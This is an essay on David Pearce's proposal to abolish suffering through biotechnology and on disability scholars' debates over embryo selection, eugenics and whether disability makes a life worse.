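# Should technology abolish suffering, and would that devalue disabled lives?

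## The proposal to abolish suffering and its first objections, 1995 to 2007

Abolitionism, or the abolitionist project, is a programme to end all involuntary suffering in humans and other animals by changing the biology that produces it. The philosopher David Pearce set it out in 1995 in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto on his website HedWeb. Pearce wants future people to have a wide range of feelings, all of them pleasant. Disability scholars object to what they see as a premise of such projects, that impairment is suffering for engineers to remove.

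People on both sides often confuse three aims: ending suffering, ending impairment, and preventing the birth of people with impairments. Ending suffering would not change the hearing of a deaf woman who enjoys her life. A cure for deafness would change her hearing but might do little for her happiness. If a clinic tests embryos for genes that cause deafness and implants only those without them, it changes which child is born but doesn't improve anyone's hearing.

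An impairment is an atypical bodily or mental condition, such as deafness or paralysis. On the medical model, disability lies in the person's impairment, and the obvious remedy is treatment. On the social model, which disabled activists in Britain developed in the 1970s and 1980s, disability lies in society's failure to accommodate the impairment. On this view, a wheelchair user cannot enter a building because the architect put in steps and no ramp. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits. Pearce, a transhumanist, founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 1998, according to *David Pearce*, a short biography on the EA Forum.

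### Why Pearce looks to biology

In the manifesto, Pearce predicted that genetic engineering and nanotechnology would remove every unpleasant experience, physical or mental, from the living world over the next thousand years or so. He made the case more briefly in *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), a talk he gave at Oxford University and at a conference on happiness. Both texts start with a claim about why ordinary progress will not abolish suffering.

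The claim concerns the hedonic set-point, the partly inherited level of well-being around which a person's mood varies. Lottery winners and newly-weds feel better for a while and then drift back to it. Psychologists call this drift the hedonic treadmill. Joelle Renstrom's *It's the End of the World as We Know It and We Feel Fantastic* (2018) traces the term to a 1971 essay by Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell. As people grow richer, their wants grow too, and they end up about as satisfied as before. Pearce adds an evolutionary explanation, that anxious, restless and jealous ancestors left more offspring than contented ones, so human brains contain feedback mechanisms that dampen good moods. Wealth, longer life and just institutions leave those mechanisms in place, so he concludes that none of them can lift average well-being above a genetic ceiling.

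For evidence he cites twin studies, the fall in suicide rates during wartime, and research on people paralysed in accidents, who he says are typically about as happy six months later as they were before. (If he is right about that, removing an impairment is a poor way of removing suffering, on his own premises.)

This evidence does not fully support his conclusion. Twin studies estimate how much of the variation among people in their current conditions is associated with their genes, not how far the average could rise if those conditions changed. Height is highly heritable, yet average heights rose when diets improved. Pearce concedes that his comparison between modern people and hunter-gatherers is hard to prove without better brain scanning. He also allows that prolonged, uncontrolled stress can lower a set-point, so social reform could still do a good deal by reducing poverty and violence,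 which cause such stress. Still, reform alone is unlikely to end suffering, because people in a rich and fair society would still grieve, envy and despair. Katherine Power (2006), in *The End of Suffering*, recalls that John Stuart Mill, depressed in his early twenties, asked himself whether he would be happy if all his political aims came true, and realized he would not.

Pearce compares three ways of changing the biology directly. The crudest is wireheading, the electrical stimulation of the brain's reward centres through implanted electrodes. A rat with such an implant will press a lever for days, ignoring food, sleep and sex, and does not seem to tire of the pleasure. Pearce grants that wireheading would end pain without harming anyone else. He objects that the pleasure stays the same whatever happens, so the wirehead loses the sensitivity to surroundings that intelligent behaviour requires.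 Wireheads would also have no interest in raising children, so natural selection would favour people who refused the electrodes.

Designer drugs might do better. Street euphoriants trigger the brain's damping mechanisms, but Pearce takes hope from an accidental discovery in the early 1950s, which he describes in a passage of the manifesto that Mutable reprinted as *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2021). Doctors at an American tuberculosis sanatorium gave patients iproniazid, a drug that slows the breakdown of dopamine, serotonin and related brain chemicals. After a few weeks many of the patients became exceptionally happy, though most had not been depressed, and they did not need increasing doses. Pearce sees a problem with relying on drugs alone, because parents would have to give every child drug cocktails from birth and the children would have to keep taking them for life. He would reserve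 drugs for fine, reversible adjustments of mood.

Pearce prefers genetic change. His model is the small minority of hyperthymic people, who are very cheerful all their lives without being manic, and who by his account are energetic, productive and responsive to events. He proposes to give everyone such a temperament, and later to add extra copies of the genes responsible once geneticists have found them. People would still return to their usual mood after good or bad events, but that mood would be much happier, and their children would inherit the change. He expects parents to bring this about, because he thinks most would choose a happy temperament for their child if they could.

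Pearce's plan to end suffering involves choosing which children to have, and he expects genetic screening of embryos to become routine. He remarks that people already practise eugenics, "crudely and incompetently", when they choose a mate, and he finds it hard to imagine a future society that would knowingly create a child with a predisposition to depression or anxiety disorders. Both conditions are impairments in the sense given above. The project aims to end unpleasant feeling, not deafness or paralysis as such, but embryo selection would prevent the birth of people with certain impairments. Pearce mentions "selecting and designing" genes together, and either could lead to a more cheerful population. But selecting means implanting a different embryo, so only designing, which alters an embryo's genes, leaves the same child to benefit.

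### Gradients of bliss

An obvious objection to abolishing suffering is that suffering is useful. Pain makes people pull their hands away from a hot stove, and discontent leads them to leave bad jobs. Pearce answers that feelings can guide behaviour as long as some are better than others, even if all of them are pleasant. He calls such a range of feelings "gradients of bliss".

Hedonic zero is the point at which experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. If a person's mood is −6 on a bad day, −1 on an ordinary day and +4 on a good one, adding 10 to each gives 4, 9 and 14. The order of the days and the gaps of 5 between them are unchanged, but no mood is below zero. Choices under risk also stay the same. Before the change, an equal chance of −6 or +4 averages −1, the same as an ordinary day. Afterwards, an equal chance of 4 or 14 averages 9, which is again the same as an ordinary day.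 A person who chooses by comparing options would therefore choose as before, and someone who preferred Mozart to Beethoven could still do so.

The example understates the problem for Pearce, because −6 is not very bad. If agony stands at −40, adding 10 leaves it at −30. To abolish suffering by a shift alone, engineers would have to add enough to raise the worst possible experience above zero. They could instead compress the bottom of the scale upwards, but that would shrink the differences among the worst states, and those differences warn of death and injury. There may also be a limit to how much pleasure a brain can register. If that limit is 10, the three moods become 4, 9 and 10, and the gap between an ordinary day and a good one falls from 5 to 1. Pearce's remedy is to enlarge the brain's reward centres, which he describes as possible in principle.

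Motivation is a harder problem. The arithmetic shows that information can survive the change, but not that a fall from 14 to 4 would make anyone snatch a hand from a stove as fast as a fall from 4 to −6 would. Bostrom, whom Power interviewed, accepts that pain could go if some other mechanism withdrew the hand, but thinks psychological pain would be much more complex to replace. Renstrom quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, who says that in theory a painless "little red flag" in the brain would be warning enough. But an animal with competing desires might overrule the flag, and Dawkins suggests that natural selection favours warnings that are hard to overrule, which may be why agony hurts so much.

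People born unable to feel pain often fail to notice burns and broken bones, and Renstrom cites their shorter lives as a warning. But Pearce would replace the pain signal, which these people lack altogether, so their case does not quite test his proposal. In support of it, he points out that raised dopamine function strengthens motivation and widens the range of activities a person finds rewarding. This is a reason to expect happy people to pursue things eagerly, but much less reason to expect them to avoid injury without pain.

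Bruce Charlton, a psychiatrist and journal editor, put a related objection to Power about whole societies. He argued that a nation that kept its citizens' moods slightly below the best possible but made them very driven would overwhelm a nation of perfectly happy people. Pearce replied that happy people are assertive and hard to dominate, and that subordinate rats stop submitting when researchers give them Prozac. Charlton agreed that happy people are often driven but maintained his objection. The objection bears on whether a happy society would last but doesn't address whether one would be good. Still, Pearce rejects wireheading partly because evolution would select against it, so he cannot dismiss the same reasoning when it applies to gradients.

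### Grief, character and the bioconservatives

Suppose the engineering worked. Bioconservatives, who oppose biotechnological enhancement in order to protect human nature, dignity or meaning, would still object. Their fullest statement on happiness came from the President's Council on Bioethics, a body that George W. Bush created in 2001 to advise him, with the physician Leon Kass in the chair. The Council had nearer prospects in view than Pearce's: drugs that blunt painful memories, antidepressants such as Prozac, and the stronger drugs that might follow them. In a chapter called "Happy Souls" in *Beyond Therapy* (2003), it argued that good feelings are worth having when they arise from a person's deeds, loves and circumstances. Kass's covering letter to the president warned against "happy feelings without the real loves, attachments, and achievements" on which flourishing depends. (The preface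 adds that not every member shared every concern.)

In one of the Council's examples, a young man who has taken Ecstasy at a party tells a stranger that he loves her and wants to marry her. He means it, and the feeling may be indistinguishable from love, but it is not based on anything he knows about her. The Council called such happiness fraudulent and argued that people do not want the pleasure of playing baseball without actually playing it.

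The Council's argument about grief goes deeper. Augustine, the early Christian bishop, wrote of his struggle to hold back tears when his mother died, and the Council asks whether he should have taken a mood-brightening drug had one existed. It thinks he would have lost something, because sorrow is the fitting response to a death, and a son who suffers less than he should risks giving his mother less significance than she deserves. The Council writes, "Nothing hurts only if nothing matters." It makes a similar case for shame, which shows that a person knows how to behave, and for dissatisfaction with oneself, without which nobody would try to improve. But it sees no nobility in major depression, and it accepts that drugs can restore a depressed patient's capacity to respond fittingly to life.

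Pearce has a good answer to part of this. He also rejects drugs that would make people feel equally well whatever happened, which would be a chemical version of wireheading. On a gradient, people would still experience setbacks as setbacks. In the 2007 talk he says that the functional counterparts of guilt, anxiety and discontent could remain without their unpleasant feel. He also thinks critics have the psychology of character backwards, because prolonged low mood produces helplessness while a better mood makes people more robust. The manifesto's list of objections includes the fear that a contented species would get stuck in a mediocre state. Pearce replied that even a mediocre result would be far better than what natural selection has produced, and that a species which finds more activities rewarding is less likely to get stuck.

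Pearce's answer falls short on grief. In the worked example, the day of a mother's funeral moves from −6 to 4, which is still the worst day of the year but is what the same person used to feel on a good day. Pearce's account implies that a feeling fits its object as long as it ranks below other feelings, in which case nothing is missing. The Council holds that some events call for sadness itself, and a mild pleasure is not sadness, however far it lies below one's average. More detail about brain chemistry would not settle that disagreement. Pearce likes to compare his project with anaesthesia. Power recounts that the city fathers of Zurich once outlawed anaesthesia because they considered pain God's punishment for sin. The comparison works well for toothache but less well for mourning, because grief is about the person who died, while a toothache is not about anything.

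The Council's argument, however, applies only to suffering that is a fitting response to something. It gives no reason to keep migraine, torture or depression that arises without cause, and much of the suffering Pearce wants to end is of that kind.

Pearce's goal is to end *involuntary* suffering, which suggests that people who value grief could keep it. Many might want to. Power reports a BBC poll in which 72% of respondents said they would not take a legal happiness drug even if it had no side-effects. But in the manifesto Pearce foresaw that future societies might outlaw deliberately re-creating today's normal consciousness as "cruel and immoral". Changing inherited genes also decides the matter before the person affected can have a view, though Pearce would no doubt point out that leaving the genes alone does too.

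### The world-destruction objection

Another objection concerns the ethics behind the project. Pearce is a negative utilitarian, which means he holds that reducing suffering is the only moral aim, or at least always comes before increasing happiness. The idea goes back to Karl Popper, who wrote in 1945 that pain "cannot be outweighed by pleasure", least of all one person's pain by another's pleasure, and that policy should seek as little avoidable suffering as possible for all. Toby Ord (2013) notes in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* that Popper was drafting principles for public policy rather than a complete moral theory, and that he set this one beside two others, tolerance of the tolerant and resistance to tyranny.

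In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), the philosopher R. N. Smart named and argued against the theory that only suffering counts morally. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Some people will certainly suffer if humanity lives on, and using the weapon would prevent this. The theory therefore makes it the ruler's duty to kill everyone, however happy most of them are. Since that would plainly be wrong, Smart concluded that the theory is wrong too.

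Pearce has never denied the force of this objection. In BLTC Research's *The Pinprick Argument* (2005), he answered on the negative utilitarian's behalf that the real world contains horrors and not just pinpricks. In a May 2025 interview with William Joy for *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On*, he said that non-existence would have been better than life as evolution has made it. He said he had no plan to bring this about, and that because the world "has no OFF switch", negative utilitarians must work on making life blissful. He argued that bliss also serves their own aim, because it removes boredom, disappointment and regret.

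As practical guidance this may be enough. It does not answer Smart, whose ruler has the switch by stipulation.

Pearce also argued that the same charge applies to classical utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight. That view would oblige a superintelligence to wipe out a blissful civilisation if it could convert the matter into something that yielded more pleasure. Simon Knutsson (2019) had worked out this parallel in detail. Suppose everyone lives in a paradise with 100 units of happiness and no suffering, and someone could painlessly kill them all and replace them with beings who have 101. A classical utilitarian must approve. Or suppose the present world holds 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, a balance of 60, and its replacement would hold 300 and 200, a balance of 100. A classical utilitarian must again approve of the killing, but a negative utilitarian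 would refuse because suffering rises from 40 to 200.

Knutsson then considers the usual defences, that killing everyone is unlikely to be the best option in practice and that utilitarians may do more good by following ordinary moral rules than by calculating. Knutsson finds that each defence works about equally well for both theories, and adds that killing to prevent terrible suffering seems less objectionable than killing to make room for happier beings. The comparison persuasively shows that Smart's argument is a poor reason for preferring classical to negative utilitarianism, but it doesn't defend either theory against the objection that people have a right not to be killed.

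It also helps Pearce less than he supposes. He accepts the label "lexical" negative utilitarian, which means that when two outcomes contain equal suffering, the happier one counts as better. Neither outcome in Knutsson's paradise contains any suffering, so the one with 101 units counts as better, and Pearce's version of the theory justifies the same massacre as classical utilitarianism.

Abolitionism does not depend on any of this. Pearce proposes to end suffering while those who would suffer go on living, and people with many different moral views can welcome that. A classical utilitarian can value the added happiness as well as the relief. Pearce calls the project "Bentham plus biotechnology", after Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. A Buddhist may prefer the Eightfold Path but shares the goal of relieving suffering. Pearce argues that people with no general moral theory already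 treat agony as urgent when it is their own or their child's, and have no good reason to treat a stranger's as less urgent. Bostrom told Power that one need not even think all suffering is bad, because a huge amount of it is unnecessary and undeserved by anybody's standards.

These views support abolishing different amounts of suffering, though. A negative utilitarian would remove even the last twinge of disappointment, whatever other goods were lost. Someone who also values fitting grief, or parents' freedom to leave their children's genes alone, might help to eliminate agony and depression but go no further. Even some self-described abolitionists would keep some suffering. Renstrom names Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who sees a purpose in "mild sorrow" because he thinks universal bliss would become boring.

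## Choosing children without disabilities: the dispute from 1999 to 2010

Pearce relies on parents to bring about the world he wants by choosing cheerful temperaments for their children. From the late 1990s, bioethicists and disability scholars argued over whether parents should make such genetic choices. The debate was mostly about conditions such as deafness and Down's syndrome, not low mood, but much of the ethics is the same. A couple who pass over an embryo with a high risk of depression and a couple who pass over one that would become a deaf child are both deciding which person will exist.

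### The expressivist objection

By 1999 doctors could test a fetus for mutations associated with some 400 conditions, from Tay-Sachs disease, which is fatal in childhood, to an extra little finger. They could treat very few of these conditions before birth. Surgeons had operated in the womb on just over fifty fetuses with spina bifida, and nobody had yet tried gene therapy on a fetus. The bioethicists Erik Parens and Adrienne Asch started from this gap in *The Disability Rights Critique of Prenatal Genetic Testing* (1999), pointing out that most parents who received bad news would use it to decide whether to have an abortion. An abortion does not make any baby healthier, although many people thought of testing as ordinary good care that helps parents to have healthy babies. Parens and Asch thought that anyone who recalled how society had treated disabled people would see why the disability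 movement found the practice dangerous.

The best-known form of this worry is the expressivist objection. In *Expressed Ableism*, Campbell and Stramondo (2023) set it out as an argument with two premises, that selecting against disability expresses a negative or disrespectful message about disabled people and that there is a moral reason not to express such a message. It follows that there is a moral reason not to select against disability. Other reasons might outweigh that one, and the conclusion does not imply that the law should forbid anything.

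Critics of testing have disagreed about what the message is. Some take it to be that disabled lives are not worth living, others that disabled people are not worth the trouble they cause. In 2005, Asch and David Wasserman described the fault as synecdoche, in which a part stands for the whole. On their account, parents who end a pregnancy because the fetus has Down's syndrome let one trait stand for everything else the child would have been. Campbell and Stramondo do not think the objection needs an exact message. They cite the case of Rebecca Cokley, a disability rights advocate with dwarfism. While she was on the operating table giving birth to her second child, the anaesthetist suggested to her obstetrician that they tie her tubes. He might have meant that people like her make bad parents, or that people like her should not be born, but she had good reason to feel insulted either way.

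*Prenatal Testing and Disability Rights*, which Parens and Asch edited in 2000, brought together disabled people, geneticists, physicians and lawyers. They could not agree on whether the disability movement's objections to testing were sound, but they recommended ways to reduce some of the problems testing causes.

Critics of the objection reply that a private choice need not carry a message. Couples in fertility clinics are not usually trying to send one, and their choices do not reliably reveal contempt. They may fear the cost of care where public services are poor, or what will happen to the child after they die. Campbell and Stramondo accept this reply but add that some choices do reveal contempt, as when parents abort a fetus with Down's syndrome because the child would make it harder to fit in at the country club. The wrong in such cases is the contempt, which would be no better if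 the parents had hidden it. A defender of the objection could say instead that some acts have a public meaning whatever the person intends, as burning a flag does. But people broadly agree on what burning a flag means, and there is no such agreement about choosing an embryo.

Another reply is that preventing a condition differs from devaluing those who have it. Parents who vaccinate a child against polio do not insult people whom polio has paralysed. This reply holds for vaccines and would hold for cures. It is less convincing for selection, which avoids the condition only by producing a different child, and Asch's point about synecdoche has more force there. Even so, the test result may be nearly all that anyone knows about an embryo. Parents who act on it are not ignoring other traits they could have known about, though they may be badly wrong about how much the tested trait would matter.

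Later writers tried to repair the objection by asking how a negative judgement could wrong anybody. *Disability, Relational Equality, and the Expressivist Objection*, a paper in the *Hastings Center Report*, looks for the answer in relational egalitarianism, the view that equality is about people relating to each other as equals and not only about how much each has. On that view, a judgement that disabled people are inferior can wrong them by helping to keep them in a lower social position. The paper acknowledges that this explanation has important limitations. Campbell and Stramondo likewise prefer to stop talking about messages and object directly to ableist motives, and to the harm disabled people suffer when others perceive such motives. These repairs make the objection more plausible but narrower. It applies most strongly to a health service that promotes screening in a society that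 already treats disabled people badly, and much less to a couple who have thought about it carefully.

### Procreative beneficence and the two embryos

While disability scholars were asking whether parents had a reason not to select, the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that they ought to. His principle of procreative beneficence, as quoted by Sparrow (2007) in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, holds that couples or single people should use "the relevant, available information" to select, from "the possible children they could have", the one "who is expected to have the best life", or one expected to have a life at least as good as the others'. The principle covers far more than disease. Hall (2013), in *Vile Sovereigns in Bioethical Debate*, notes that Savulescu applies it to asthma and bad temper, and that he thinks parents should act on a genetic link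 to quality of life however weak it is. The philosopher Timothy Murphy (2009) quotes him as saying that parents who fail to prevent their children from getting depression harm them, a claim similar to Pearce's views.

That last claim holds for a child who already exists, but not for a choice between embryos, because of what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Suppose a couple have two embryos and will implant one. The first would grow into a deaf child and the second into a hearing child, and both children would have lives well worth living. If the couple implant the first, the deaf girl who is born cannot complain that they should have chosen the other, because then she would not exist. No hearing child exists to complain either. The same reasoning applies in reverse if they implant the second, so neither choice makes anyone worse off.

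In *There Can Be No Moral Obligation to Eradicate All Disability*, Bennett (2014) uses this reasoning against John Harris, a British philosopher who holds that choosing the deaf embryo is as wrong as deafening a hearing child. Someone who deafens a child takes away an ability the child had and would probably want to keep, whereas the girl from the deaf embryo never had hearing to lose. Bennett accepts that parents have a duty not to create a child whose suffering would outweigh everything good in its life, but deafness does not cause suffering on that scale.

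So if choosing the deaf embryo is wrong, it must be wrong without being bad for any particular person. Derek Parfit, the philosopher whose work Harris draws on, suggested that such a choice could be wrong because it leaves the world with less of what makes life worth living than it could have had. Bennett thinks this idea has unacceptable consequences, because if the total is what matters, people have a duty to keep having children, and an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. She also argues that a duty to avoid disability for the sake of a better world, rather than for the child's sake, inevitably involves ranking disabled people below others.

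That argument overlooks the difference between judging that a life would go better and judging that the person who lives it would be worth more. A woman who delays pregnancy until she has recovered from an illness, so that her child will be healthier, does not think that less healthy children matter less. Sparrow (2011) opposes Savulescu, but in *A Not-So-New Eugenics* he sets out a strong intuition that supports selecting against disability. Parents should obviously remove an environmental hazard that would give their child a serious disability. Most people think that parents who could avoid the same disability by choosing another embryo have a similar reason to do so, although no particular child would benefit.

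Pearce needs an impersonal reason of this kind whenever he recommends selecting embryos. As a negative utilitarian he has one, because he wants less suffering in the world regardless of who would have suffered.

### The charge of eugenics

Disability scholars objected to Savulescu on different grounds. Hall argues that he treats disability as a genetic trait to screen out, and so hides society's part in producing it. She also takes up the feminist bioethicist Christine Overall's complaint that Savulescu writes of "couples" and "single reproducers" but never mentions the women who would have to go through IVF, with its costs and medical risks, to meet the obligation he describes.

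Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, thought the principle sounded plausible only because Savulescu conflated two claims. The first, which is trivially true, is that parents who believe an embryo has some advantage have a reason to choose it. The second, which does not follow from the first, is that they are obliged to choose the best embryo and do wrong if they don't. No one holds parents to that standard once the child is born. If they had to maximise a child's prospects, they would have to spend all their spare income on education and teach the child English, Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. Murphy likewise thinks parents owe a child only a reasonable chance to form and pursue its own idea of a good life.

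If the obligation is real, Sparrow argues, all parents in the same environment should want the same child, because one set of genes will nearly always offer better prospects there than another. If a stranger's spare embryo had better prospects than any of their own, they should implant that one. Prospects also depend partly on prejudice. In a racist and sexist society, a white boy can expect an easier life than a black girl, so parents would be obliged to choose white boys. Sparrow concludes that the new eugenics, which its advocates present as pluralist and concerned with individual welfare, favors much the same people as the old.

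Savulescu had recognised the problem about prejudice. According to Hall, he conceded that parents in a society that favours men have good reason to choose boys, at least until girls became scarce. According to Sparrow, he also held that the right response to injustice is to change society rather than the child's genes. This second answer is better, but it limits his case for selecting against disability. If society should respond to racism by ending it, it should also build ramps where steps shut people out. Parents would then have a duty to select against a disability only so far as it would make life worse in a just society, and the disability movement disputed how much worse it would make life. Gregor Wolbring, a Canadian disability scholar, similarly argued that every argument for banning sex selection works equally well for banning selection against impairments, yet many legal instruments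 treat the two differently.

The main reply to the charge of eugenics is that parents remain legally free. Savulescu never proposed compelling anyone, and compulsion was the cruellest part of the old eugenics. Sparrow agrees that someone can consistently call a choice wrong and say the state should allow it. But he points out that someone who holds this view should be ready, in many circumstances, to tell parents they are doing wrong and try to change their minds.

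Legal freedom makes a very large moral difference that it would be unfair to ignore, but it doesn't show that the aims are different. In the Gen-ethisches Netzwerk interview *The security debate is a red herring* (2024), Wolbring recalls the case of Leilani Muir, who sued the government of Alberta in the 1990s over the province's sterilisation programme. The defence argued that the eugenics board had acted when people had few contraceptives, whereas now they could take the pill, see a genetic counsellor or abort a disabled fetus. Wolbring argues that the defence was presenting sterilisation and selective abortion as older and newer ways of doing the same thing.

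Sparrow also argues that if pleasure were the measure of the best life, parents should choose the embryo with the highest base level of serotonin and, with better technology, engineer children to live in permanent ecstasy. He thinks no sensible critic would accept this, but Pearce accepts much of it. Pearce would reject unvarying ecstasy for the reasons he rejects wireheading, but he wants parents to raise the base level. Sparrow offers little argument against raising it beyond the remark that a good life is more than a pleasant one, which Pearce can accept.

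### The couple who wanted a deaf child

Murphy retells a story that the journalist Liza Mundy reported in 2002, about two deaf women near Washington who wanted a deaf child. They asked a fertility clinic for sperm from a deaf donor, but the clinic did not accept deaf men as donors. They then asked a deaf acquaintance whose family had been deaf for several generations. He agreed, and they had a deaf daughter and, about five years later, a son with some hearing in one ear. A doctor recommended a hearing aid for the boy, but his mothers declined. They said that they would have loved a hearing child, but that a deaf one was a special blessing.

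Many Deaf people, who capitalise the word to mark a culture rather than a diagnosis, regard themselves as a linguistic minority. They have their own languages, such as American Sign Language, and do not think they lack anything essential. On this view, the two women wanted a child who would share their language, as most parents do. The philosopher Teresa Blankmeyer Burke defended such choices in 2005, provided the parents are deaf themselves and can give the child a language from the start. The history of Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, also supports such choices. Deafness was once so common there that many hearing islanders learned to sign, and being deaf was not much of a burden.

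Critics object that the child has a right to an open future, meaning that parents should not close off ways of life before the child can choose among them. A hearing child of deaf parents can grow up signing and belong to both the deaf and hearing worlds, while a deaf child will find it much harder to enter the hearing world. Murphy does not think deafness prevents anyone from forming and pursuing a good life, but he also concludes that the choice was morally unwise. He argues that hearing is good in itself, because of music and the voices of people one loves, and that no advantage of Deaf culture can replace that. As evidence, he points out that hearing adults almost never deafen themselves.

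Hearing people rarely choose to become deaf, but this shows little about whether being deaf from birth is a disadvantage. Nobody denies that becoming deaf is harmful. A hearing adult who went deaf would lose a language, a way of working and much of a social life, all built on hearing, and someone born deaf loses none of these.

The open-future objection also runs into the non-identity problem. With a different donor the women would have had a different daughter, so their choice did not deprive this one of a hearing future she could have had. Their refusal of the hearing aid for their son is harder to defend, although the choice of donor attracted most of the attention. The boy already existed, and the aid might have given him more options, so by Bennett's own test refusing it is the kind of decision that can harm a child. How serious the harm was depends on how much he would have heard with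 the aid, and on whether he could take it up later with the same benefit.

Savulescu's principle implies that the women chose wrongly, if he is right that hearing children can expect better lives. But he argued that the law should let deaf parents make such choices. Sparrow attributes this position partly to the non-identity problem: parents who choose a less than optimal child are guilty at most of "harmless wrongdoing", because their choice doesn't make that child worse off. Hall adds that Savulescu believes in a right to procreative liberty, which competes with the duty to choose the best child. Murphy also thinks the law need not interfere. Very few participants wanted to stop the two women, and the dispute was mostly about whether the women deserved criticism.

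### Hughes and Wolbring

By 2010 some transhumanists were looking for common ground with the disability movement. James Hughes (2010), in *Defining Disability in an Age of Enhancement*, accepted much of the social model and saw no problem with someone who preferred wheels to legs or sign language to a cochlear implant, but he did not accept opposition to cures. Some activists had attacked the actor Christopher Reeve, who was paralysed in a riding accident, for campaigning for a cure for spinal injuries instead of against discrimination. Hughes called this position "pro-disability" and said, without giving figures, that the great majority of disabled people reject it and gladly take cures when they can get them.

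Hughes's best argument concerns literacy. Until the last century most people could not read, and illiteracy became a disability only when society began to expect reading, as the social model would predict. Yet nobody thinks that society should merely accommodate people who cannot read, or that teaching them insults them. Hughes inferred that sight, hearing and walking are also good to have, and that public policy should help as many people as possible to have them. The analogy makes a good case for offering cures but not for selection, because a literacy campaign teaches people to read and does not arrange for other people to be born in their place. Hughes acknowledged that his side and the disability movement still disagreed about prenatal screening, though he thought both wanted parents to choose with good information about disabled people's lives.

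Wolbring, who wore artificial legs as a doctoral student, saw enhancement as ableism extended to everyone. *The Politics of Ableism* (Wolbring 2008) defines ableism broadly, as the habit of treating certain abilities as essential and judging people by whether they have them. The standard so far has been what is typical of the species. Wolbring expected it to rise once technology could take people beyond that, until people saw every body as "limited, defective and in need of constant improvement". Billions of people who could not afford the improvements, or did not want them, would become disabled although their bodies had not changed. He called them the "techno-poor disabled".

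Hughes made almost the same prediction, that everybody will be disabled by comparison with what technology makes possible. He thought the outcome would be good if most people could get the technology and choose what to use. In a 2010 interview, *Human Enhacement Through the Ableism Lens*, Wolbring doubted that access would ever be equal, since the world has not managed to share out food and water. And wider access would not help people who preferred to stay as they were. *Disability and Human Enhancement*, Lysette Chaproniere's 2023 doctoral thesis, offers a way to accept Wolbring's prediction without opposing enhancement. If unenhanced people come to count as disabled, society will owe them the accessibility it owes disabled people now.

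Wolbring rejects the appeal to a fixed human nature and thinks that simply banning enhancements is untenable while people still want them, so he is not a bioconservative. This may be why Hall, citing a 2012 work by Wasserman, reports that Wolbring identifies as a transhumanist, but Wolbring's own writing gives this claim little support. In 2008 he warned against "the transhumanist norm". In the lecture *The Realpolitik of Ableism*, Wolbring (2011) calls Hughes and George Dvorsky "leading transhumanists" without including himself, and in the 2024 interview he again speaks of transhumanists as other people, whose goals he distrusts.

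In the 2010 interview Wolbring was also unconvinced by the argument that enhancement would relieve suffering, because it would cause new suffering under present social conditions and because society could relieve much existing suffering in other ways. Pearce would answer that stronger legs and sharper memories would cause new suffering but a higher hedonic set-point would not, since people with a high enough set-point would not suffer from being left behind. That answer covers only people whose set-point has been raised. In a population that never felt worse than mildly pleased, a person with today's ordinary moods would seem gravely ill and would be one of Wolbring's techno-poor.

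## Whether disability itself makes a life worse: the debate since 2012

Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence and Hughes's argument for cures both rest on the belief that a disability usually makes a life worse. After 2010 several disability scholars attacked that belief. Rosemarie Garland-Thomson, an American scholar of literature and disability, even defended keeping disability in the world. Her 2012 paper *The Case for Conserving Disability* compares disability with biodiversity and historic buildings, which people also try to conserve.

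### Conserving disability

Garland-Thomson argues against what she calls eugenic logic, the belief that the world would be better if disability could be eliminated. Zahid (2016) explains in *A Defense of “The Case for Conserving Disability”* that the phrase covers not only coercive programmes but also health campaigns and social justice efforts that most people regard as common sense. Garland-Thomson also defines disability broadly, as a conflict between a body and the world around it. By this definition, nearly everyone who lives long enough becomes disabled.

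She claims that disability has narrative, epistemic and ethical benefits. It gives people stories for understanding themselves and one another. It also gives them knowledge that typical bodies do not, and she cites Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and relied on her other senses. Finally, it builds solidarity and teaches people to love someone whose future they cannot plan. Her hardest example is Emily Rapp, whose son Ronan was born with Tay-Sachs disease. Rapp called her love for him blissful, but said that she would have ended the pregnancy if she had known about the disease. Rapp's story shows that great love can exist alongside terrible illness, but this does not by itself give a reason to want the illness to continue.

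Zahid, who is mostly sympathetic, points out that temporary illness might supply similar stories and that other shared hardships might create similar solidarity. She thinks the case for conservation fails unless disability is the only source of these benefits. This test is too strict, since there can be good reason to keep one source of a benefit even when others exist. But the case for conservation should also consider who bears the burden, much of which may fall on disabled people.

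Sparrow (2015), in *Imposing Genetic Diversity*, asked whether anyone would create impairments for these benefits if they did not already exist. He borrowed the method from Bostrom and Ord, who suggest that opponents of a change imagine it has already happened and ask whether they would undo it. In Sparrow's story, after a mysterious event in 2050, almost no children are born with Down's syndrome, cystic fibrosis or many other conditions. Some bioethicists propose to restore the old rate by adding to the water supply a chemical that would help sperm carrying these conditions to fertilise eggs. The policy would change which people are born, so it would make nobody worse off, but many readers will recoil from it.

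In a starker case, Sparrow imagines that researchers discover everyone else is happier when a few very severely disabled people live among them, and the government arranges the birth of some people whose lives will be barely worth living. He calls these people "genetic scapegoats" because the government would be using them for other people's good. He concludes that if we would not impose impairments on people to benefit others, we have little reason to preserve impairments by restricting genetic selection.

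This is a strong objection to keeping impairments because they are useful. It has much less force against parents who only decline a test, since they are not using their child for anything. It also assumes that the people with impairments have worse lives than others would have had. Sparrow defends that assumption by arguing that if losing both legs would make his infant daughter's life worse, being born without them would also have been worse for her. The example is well chosen, because an infant has few habits or plans to lose. But many disability scholars would deny that a life without legs must be worse.

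In a 2015 commentary, Russell Powell argued that genetic disease will inevitably become more common under modern medicine and public health, so anyone who wants to conserve its current distribution will have to intervene in the genes people pass on. He called this practical difficulty an "Evolutionary Catch 22". It complicates Garland-Thomson's comparison with conservation, though someone can value disabled people's place in the world without wanting to keep their numbers constant.

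### The mere-difference view

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who is disabled, argued in *Valuing Disability, Causing Disability* (2014) and her book *The Minority Body* (2016) that disability makes a person different but does not by itself make them worse off overall. This mere-difference view does not depend on whether disability is useful to other people. On the opposing bad-difference view, disabled people would be, or would probably be, worse off even in a society that treated them justly.

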